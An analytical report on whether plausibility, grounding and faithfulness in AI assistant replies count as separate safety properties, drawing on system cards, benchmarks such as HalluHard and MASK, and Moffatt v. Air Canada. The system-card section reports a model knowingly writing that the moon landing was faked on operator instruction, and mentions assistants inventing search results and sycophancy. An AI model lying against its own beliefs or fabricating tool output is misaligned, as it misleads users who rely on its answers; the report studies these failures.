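For safety, three workers judged replies to 1,458 user turns from conversations that people had designed to provoke the model. A reply passed if, for every safety objective, at least two of the three found no violation. A false claim that could hurt someone might fail on both safety and groundedness, while a harmless one would fail only on groundedness. A reply that contains a supported claim can still fail on safety. An early version of the model, playing Mount Everest, told a user who asked how tall it was that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the user was probably not worthy of such information yet. Thoppilan and colleagues classed this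 rudeness as a safety problem.

They fine-tuned the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to predict the workers' quality and safety ratings. It could then write several candidate replies, discard those with a low predicted safety score, and pick the remaining one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

In the second stage, the model learned to draft a reply, send queries to a search system, read the results and rewrite the draft. In one example, the draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. This sounds plausible, but by the paper's dates Miró's career was over before Gascoigne held a solo exhibition in the early 1970s. After two searches, the model wrote instead that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arrangement, and it linked to a gallery's page.

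Fine-tuning raised the scores for quality, safety and groundedness. Making the model larger had improved quality and groundedness but had done little for safety. Safety improved a good deal once the model learned from the safety ratings. Groundedness rose in the first stage of fine-tuning, before the model had learned to search, and again in the second. The final model reached 73.2% for groundedness, 65% for citation accuracy and 92.3% for sensibleness. It still scored well below crowd workers with search tools on both safety and groundedness.

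These figures come from different sets of conversations, but they fit the pattern in Chiesurin and colleagues' study, where nearly every reply was plausible and far fewer were grounded. DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, from the same year, also had separate ratings for plausibility and support.

### Current system cards

AI companies now publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has separate chapters on harmful requests, alignment and capabilities. The "Honesty and hallucinations" section is in the alignment chapter, and two of its tests concern what a user can believe.

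The first test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions on 41 topics without giving the model a search tool or documents, so it measures factuality rather than grounding. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model could get that score with 57% correct and 43% declined, or with 75% correct, 18% incorrect and 7% declined, so Anthropic also reports the three shares separately. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

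The second test, MASK, measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. On its 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. For example, when the operator's instructions called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked, after reasoning that the claim was false but did little harm. Such a reply is a lie in the ordinary sense, unlike the mistakes that AA-Omniscience counts.

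Anthropic's closest measure to grounding is "input hallucination", which appears under the heading "Misleading users" in another part of the alignment chapter. It covers inventing or "materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns". Two AI models ran about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1 in an automated audit, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than its predecessors. The word "materially" suggests that a small unsupported detail might pass, so the measure is probably looser than the grounding tests in dialogue research.

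Anthropic released a newer version, 5.2, in November 2026. In its system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, "Honesty" is still part of the alignment chapter.

OpenAI treats hallucination and deception as separate categories. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "Hallucinations" is a separate chapter from "Model Safety", "Health" and "Alignment". The alignment chapter covers deception and includes a test with a broken search tool under the heading "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) keeps the same order. An assistant that invented search results after its tool failed would be giving an ungrounded answer, but OpenAI could reasonably classify it as deception.

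The hallucination chapter has one listed subsection, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". The title suggests that OpenAI tests the model on conversations in which users reported a problem. Such a test uses realistic questions, but it would leave out errors that users didn't notice, and people often miss errors in fluent answers.

OpenAI still seems to treat hallucination as related to safety, despite the separate chapter. Its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public web page, was set up to record both hallucination rates and how likely models are to produce harmful content, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI described these evaluations as one part of its decisions about safety and deployment.

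Google has treated grounding more like a skill than a safety issue. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists FACTS test results in the same table as mathematics and coding scores, and reports safety evaluations separately.

### Products and official frameworks

Microsoft and Amazon sell tools that check grounding, and both companies treat it as a safeguard in some tools and a quality measure in others. In 2024, Microsoft added "groundedness detection" to Azure AI Content Safety, a service that also filters hate and violence, but its tools for evaluating applications treat groundedness as a quality measure. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails includes a "contextual grounding check" that can block a reply in a running application, while Amazon's evaluation tools list faithfulness with quality measures and harmfulness under responsible AI.

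The difference comes from how developers use the checks. They use a grounding score to compare two versions of a system before release, and they can use a similar score to block individual replies after release. Amazon's check also scores relevance to the user's question, and developers can set a minimum for each score. A reply that meets both minimums comes close to being faithful in the stricter sense.

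Among official frameworks, the 2024 generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (AI 600-1) gives ungrounded answers the most prominence, listing "Confabulation" as one of 12 risks. The term covers confidently stated false content that may mislead users. It also covers output that departs from the input or contradicts the system's earlier statements, so it includes some failures of grounding as well as false claims.

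The safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A tendency to hallucinate appears only in a list of model traits that developers should consider when they look for further risks.

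AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, has 12 hazard categories, none of them for ungrounded answers. An unsupported reply could still fall under "defamation" or "specialized advice", depending on its subject. For example, an invented dosage might count as specialized advice, but an invented museum opening time would fit neither category.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

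In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim about a wrong chatbot answer that cost a customer money. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

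The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to another page on Air Canada's site with the opposite rule, that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first purchase, but Air Canada would not pay. In February 2023, an employee pointed to the link and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

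The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading", that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

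In this case, the tribunal also did not accept a link to the correct source as an excuse for a wrong summary of it. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link, but it had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 that the tribunal used, so the damages seem to be C$10 too low.)

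Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the case may not be an example of AI hallucination, although people often cite it as one. A language model may have invented the rule, or the chatbot may have repeated an old policy or a badly written script. The source affects whether the reply was grounded, but probably not the legal outcome. The reply was plausible but not grounded in the page it linked to. If the chatbot had copied it from an outdated internal document, the reply would have been fully grounded in that document, and Moffatt would still have received misleading information that the company hadn't checked.

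Air Canada also mentioned terms in its contract with passengers but didn't submit them, so the tribunal never decided whether a disclaimer would have protected the company. Warnings mattered in an American case the following year, *Walters v. OpenAI*. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about such errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The two rulings don't conflict, because *Walters* was a defamation case with a different legal test, but in both it mattered whether the reader had good reason to believe the answer.

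### Measurements of current assistants

Researchers and fact-checkers outside the companies have begun to measure how often assistants give ungrounded answers. For its benchmark, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. In the first phase, which Full Fact describes in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand and compared them with their own answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

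The staff used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Factuality includes avoiding hallucination and transparency includes citing good sources, but grounding is not a criterion of its own.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied to all four nations. In an earlier analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that multiple models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims, sometimes even after the charity had published articles about them.

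In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) define hallucination as a lack of grounding. They treat stale training data, failed searches and faulty reasoning as separate problems, so they would not classify an outdated answer as a hallucination. They also doubt that checking whether a model sticks to a supplied document measures only hallucination, because the result depends on how well the model follows the instruction to use only that document.

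Their test instead requires the model to cite sources for its factual claims. The test has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model simulates the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

Outside programming, the judge is a system built on GPT-5-mini. It extracts claims that come with a citation, searches the web for each cited source, and opens the full text where it can, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim, and counts the claim as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model correctly cited a paper on the SimpleQA test but added that the test's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

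The next table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims for two models from late 2025. For programming, the figures are instead the percentage of replies that install, import or call something that doesn't exist, as judged by GPT-5-mini with web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
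| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search helped a great deal with research and medicine, but it made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Opus slightly worse on programming. At an error rate of 30% per claim, a reply with five claims would be error-free only 17% of the time (0.7⁵) if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in particular replies, which would make the true share of error-free replies higher.

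Search mainly fixed the references. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still didn't support 51.6% of the claims. With search, 7.0% of Opus's claims had a faulty reference and 29.5% weren't supported by the cited source. One reason for the unsupported claims, according to Fan and colleagues, is that many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A user who only checked that the cited papers existed would have missed most of these errors.

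To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labeling more than 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about whether the source supported the claim, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%. These figures are fairly close, but they come from only ten replies in one subject. The judge also considers only claims that have a citation, so a model that cites less could have fewer of its claims checked.

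In the three subjects with citations, models tended to hallucinate more in later turns. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes, since between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. A test with single questions would miss both effects.

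## Should the three count as separate safety properties?

Developers have good reason to give grounding its own safety score in assistants that answer from documents, especially where a wrong answer could hurt someone. Faithfulness is mostly a combination of grounding and whether the reply answers the question, and developers can score those two separately. Plausibility matters for safety because it makes a reply's other faults harder to notice, but it isn't a safety property in itself.

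These verdicts depend on four questions that one could ask about any proposed safety property.

| Question | Plausibility | Grounding | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it vary independently of the others? | yes | yes | hardly from grounding, in the ratings so far |
| Does its failure cause harm that other safety measures miss? | seldom | yes | yes, mainly when the reply is also ungrounded |
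| Does it improve by itself as models become more capable? | it is already near its maximum | only partly | only partly |
| Can people measure it well enough to set a threshold? | people can, but LLM judges do poorly | well enough to compare systems, not to set a fixed limit | no better than grounding |

### Telling one property from another

Social scientists have a standard way to check whether two tests measure different things. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, scores from tests of the same property should correlate (convergent validity), and scores from tests of different properties should correlate less (discriminant validity). If a grounding test ranked models exactly as a mathematics test did, it would be hard to argue that the two tests measured different things.

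Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 48 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently, while reasoning tests ranked them much as knowledge tests did. One popular social bias test correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A benchmark's name is therefore weak evidence of what it measures.

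*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on grounding and three other kinds of factual accuracy. In the published scores, grounding has a rank correlation of 0.28 with recalling facts from memory and 0.04 with answering questions using web search. This suggests that grounding is a separate property from factuality.

Fifteen models are too few to rule out a strong correlation, since a measured correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true one of about 0.7. Small samples can be misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that two safety tests for AI agents had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18.

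The choice of judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, could also have affected the grounding scores. The four models with the highest grounding scores were three Gemini models and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues used two judges because models tend to favor their own output, but each judge could still have favored models from its own family.

### A polite reply with the wrong dose

The argument for a separate grounding score is that other safety tests can miss ungrounded answers. Suppose a parent asks how often a child can take a medicine. The leaflet says every eight hours, but the assistant replies "every four hours." The request is innocent and the reply is inoffensive, so tests of refusal or bias are unlikely to flag it. A model could do well on all 39 safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues collected and still make this mistake. It could also do well on a medical knowledge exam and still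 misread the leaflet.

Separate scores also show trade-offs that a single safety score would hide. For example, Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked risky.

Grounding can similarly conflict with helpfulness, because an assistant that always says "I don't know" never makes an unsupported claim. The memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* measures factuality, but it shows a similar tradeoff. OpenAI's o3 model declined only 1.9% of the questions and got 57.0% right, while GPT-5 declined 13.3% and got 55.7% right. GPT-5 therefore got about 31% of the questions wrong, compared with 41% for o3, and its share of correct answers was only about one percentage point lower. That looks like a good tradeoff for medical questions, but GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions, which few users would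 accept.

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that training a model to be truthful and training it to refuse harmful requests can also work against each other. The paper proposes separating the model's internal features for refusal from those for hallucination, so that changing one does less damage to the other. A developer who measured only refusal or only truthfulness would miss this conflict.

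### Is an ungrounded reply dishonest?

One could instead treat grounding as part of honesty. An assistant that answers from a manual implies that the manual supports its answer. If it adds a detail that isn't in the manual, it misrepresents its evidence, even if the detail is true. On this view, Anthropic is right to put hallucination and honesty in the same section of its system card.

The difficulty is that honesty depends on what the speaker believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone else believe it. Their test has 1,500 examples and works in three steps:

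1. The researchers ask a model about a fact several times in a neutral way. If its answers are consistent, they treat them as its belief.
2. They put the same model under pressure to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement.
3. Another model converts both replies into definite answers, and a program compares them.

Honesty is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, and accuracy is the share in which its belief is true. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because a model without a consistent belief can't be scored as lying, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often. Even so, the results are good evidence that a more knowledgeable model isn't automatically more honest.

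By this definition, an assistant that misreads "eight hours" as "four hours" has made a mistake but hasn't lied. Conversely, a reply can be grounded but contradict the model's own belief. Suppose a passage wrongly names Seville as the capital of Spain, and a model that otherwise always answers "Madrid" replies "Seville" without comment.

A test modeled on MASK could separate the two kinds of ungrounded reply. After an unsupported answer, a researcher would neutrally ask the model whether the passage supports the claim. If the model consistently answers no, the original reply misrepresented the source, and it makes sense to call that dishonest. If it answers yes, the model misread the passage. Both replies mislead the parent with the sick child equally, so an honesty score can't replace a grounding score.

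### Do more capable models fix it anyway?

If grounding improves whenever models improve, a separate safety score may do more harm than good. A company could train a larger model, report a better grounding score and call the result progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice "safetywashing" and look for benchmarks that allow it.

For each of 26 chat models, they first combined the scores on 12 capability benchmarks into a single number, the first principal component. This is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, here about 71%. They then correlated the scores on each safety benchmark with that number, setting the scores so that higher always meant safer.

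| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | having confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
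| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

(The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on one capability benchmark, not with the combined score.)

The paper counts correlations below 0.4 as low and finds that about half of its safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. TruthfulQA complicates the view that truthfulness is a safety property, since researchers often used it to test honesty. The models it tested are now old, but the paper's method is still useful.

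None of these benchmarks tests grounding directly. QuALITY comes closest, but it tests whether a model can find the right answer in a passage, not whether the model adds things the passage doesn't contain. Newer evidence suggests this difference matters.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations and used a language model to check each claim in the summaries. Larger models did better overall. Models that reason step by step before answering wrote more complete summaries, but they did no better on grounding than other models and sometimes did worse. The conversations supported 96.4% of GPT-5's claims and 96.3% of those by the older GPT-4o. For one large Qwen model, the share was 95.3% in the version that doesn't reason and 93.9% in the version that does.

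In a more direct test, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained medical question-answering models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. When training rewarded only correct answers, the models' scores for grounding in evidence fell by 6.4 and 7.3 points. The larger model was more accurate but lost at least as much grounding. Adding a reward for grounding removed the loss in both models.

The scores in *The FACTS Leaderboard* show a similar split. Gemini 3 Pro recalled facts much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.4% against 63.2%) but did worse on grounding (69.0% against 74.2%). GPT-5.1 also had a lower grounding score than GPT-5, but it did worse on the other three tests as well, so its drop is weak evidence of a problem specific to grounding.

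The most likely explanation is that more capable models understand documents better, but that whether they keep to a document depends on what developers reward. That is a good reason to keep measuring grounding.

Even a high correlation wouldn't settle whether the three should count as separate safety properties. *Safetywashing* uses it mainly to argue about where researchers should spend their effort, since larger models may fix some problems without special work. But a hospital has to decide whether today's model is good enough, and even the best one available could fall short. The summaries in Zhou and colleagues' study contained about 22 claims on average. With 96.4% of claims supported, and assuming errors were independent, only about 45% of summaries that long would have no unsupported claims (0.964²²).

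### Setting a threshold

Current judges don't measure grounding accurately enough for a rule such as "at least 95% of replies must be grounded". Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 replies. Their published percentages imply that people rated 252 replies grounded and 68 ungrounded, which gives the following counts for the two judges they chose.

| Judge | Ungrounded replies caught (of 68) | Grounded replies wrongly failed (of 252) | Accuracy |
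|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| A program that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8% |

The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, scores would range from about 42% for a model with no grounded replies to about 78% for a model with only grounded replies, so no model could reach 95%. But o3 scored 36.2%, so either the judges' error rates differ between models or the separate check for evasive replies disqualified many of o3's. In either case, the score doesn't measure the true share of grounded replies.

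The choice of statistic matters too. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a test in which models have to recognize unsafe behavior by AI agents. Its main score is F1 for the label "unsafe". If a share π of the examples is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

On R-Judge this is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. The same formula applies to grounding judges. A program that labelled all 320 of Cheng and colleagues' replies "grounded" would get an F1 of 0.88 for that label, while the judges they chose got 0.85 and 0.80. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the F1 scores for the two labels, which gives the program only 0.44.

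Agreement between two automatic scores is also weak evidence that either is valid. In part of their study, Desai and colleagues found that the use of an LLM judge was a better predictor than a shared subject of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. So a new grounding score could agree with an established safety score only because language models graded both.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about half of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A threshold needs both evidence of validity and an estimate of uncertainty. Even with perfect raters, a score of 95% on 500 replies has a margin of error of about two points.

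For now, a relative rule is more realistic. A developer could require that a new version be at least as grounded as the old one on the same questions.

### Medicine, law and small talk

Whether an unsupported sentence does harm depends on the conversation. A short story needs no source, and nobody is hurt if a chatbot invents a favorite color. But a tenant who asks how much notice a lease requires could lose money if the answer is wrong. Grounding therefore seems to be a safety property only in some uses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* already leaves out prompts that call for creative replies.

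Zhou and colleagues' results show how a single threshold for all uses could go wrong. Models' summaries of everyday chat were the least grounded of the six kinds they tested. GPT-5 scored 93.1% on everyday chat and 96.5% on healthcare conversations. A threshold of 95% would have failed its chat summaries and passed its healthcare summaries, although Zhou and colleagues call the errors in healthcare a critical concern.

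But the developer of a general assistant can't sort conversations in advance. Someone may chat about having a cold and then ask whether it's safe to drink alcohol with a painkiller. It would be better to apply the requirement to claims than to whole products. A reply should be grounded whenever it presents information as coming from a document, and the limits should be stricter where users are likely to act on the answer and could be harmed.

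Even in medicine, a grounded reply can be false. If the source leaflet gives an outdated dose, a grounding check will pass a reply that repeats it and fail one that gives the correct new dose from the model's general knowledge. A developer who enforced only a grounding threshold would train the assistant to repeat the mistake.

The remedy is to check the documents themselves and to let the assistant add outside information if it labels it as such. If the assistant says, "The leaflet says every four hours, but current guidance says every eight," a rater can check the first half against the leaflet and the second half for truth, so grounding is used alongside factuality instead of replacing it.

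### Does faithfulness need its own score?

The share of faithful replies is the share of grounded replies multiplied by the share of those that also answer the question and fit the conversation. For the trained model in Chiesurin and colleagues' study, this is 62.4% × 92.6% = 57.8%. Like GopherCite's joint score, the faithful share doesn't show which part failed.

*Safetywashing* gives an example of the trouble a combined score can cause. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, combines calibration with accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while that of calibration error alone was only 0.20. A faithfulness score could likewise rise because a model had become better at understanding questions, even if its grounding had not changed. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite property separately, which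 seems right here.

Raters should record whether each reply is grounded and whether it answers the question, because two separate averages don't show how many replies do both. If 90% of replies are grounded and 90% answer the question, anywhere from 80% to 90% could do both. The share of faithful replies, meaning those that do both, can then be calculated from the same ratings without a separate test.

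A good grounding check also catches some of the most dangerous unfaithful replies. Suppose the leaflet gives the dose as two tablets for adults and one for children, and the assistant answers a question about a child's dose with "two tablets." A checker that reads the question as well as the leaflet, as RAGAS does, can reject this as unsupported. Most of the unfaithful replies that pass such a check are evasive or irrelevant, which is usually more annoying than dangerous. A reply can also be faithful without being complete. "One tablet" is faithful even if it leaves out the leaflet's warning about other medicines.

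### Plausibility as a risk factor

An implausible error often gives itself away, while a plausible one is easy to accept. A simple model of the effect is

share of replies that mislead = share that are wrong × chance that the user accepts a wrong reply.

Plausibility affects how often users accept an assistant's errors. Suppose one assistant is wrong in 10% of its replies and users accept 30% of those errors, so 3% of its replies mislead them. Another is wrong in 5% of its replies, but it sounds so sensible that users accept 80% of its errors. It misleads them with 4% of its replies, despite making half as many errors.

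Chiesurin and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately make fake news more convincing by having a model repeat more of the user's own words.

Plausibility would make a poor safety target, because raising it could make errors harder to notice and lowering it would make good replies worse too. It is more useful in combination with grounding. In Chiesurin and colleagues' study, only plausible replies could count as grounded, so subtracting the grounded percentage from the plausible percentage gives the share of replies that were plausible but ungrounded. This was 1.2% for people, 34.8% for the trained model, 53.8% for GPT-3 with passages and 69.0% for GPT-3 alone. GPT-3 alone had the lowest plausibility score of the four, yet it produced the most plausible but ungrounded replies. Some of them may have been true, but a user would have had no easy way to tell which.

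A developer could also use plausibility to decide how strict to be about errors. To limit misleading replies to 1%, an assistant can make errors in about 3.3% of its replies if users accept 30% of those errors, but in only 1.25% if they accept 80%.
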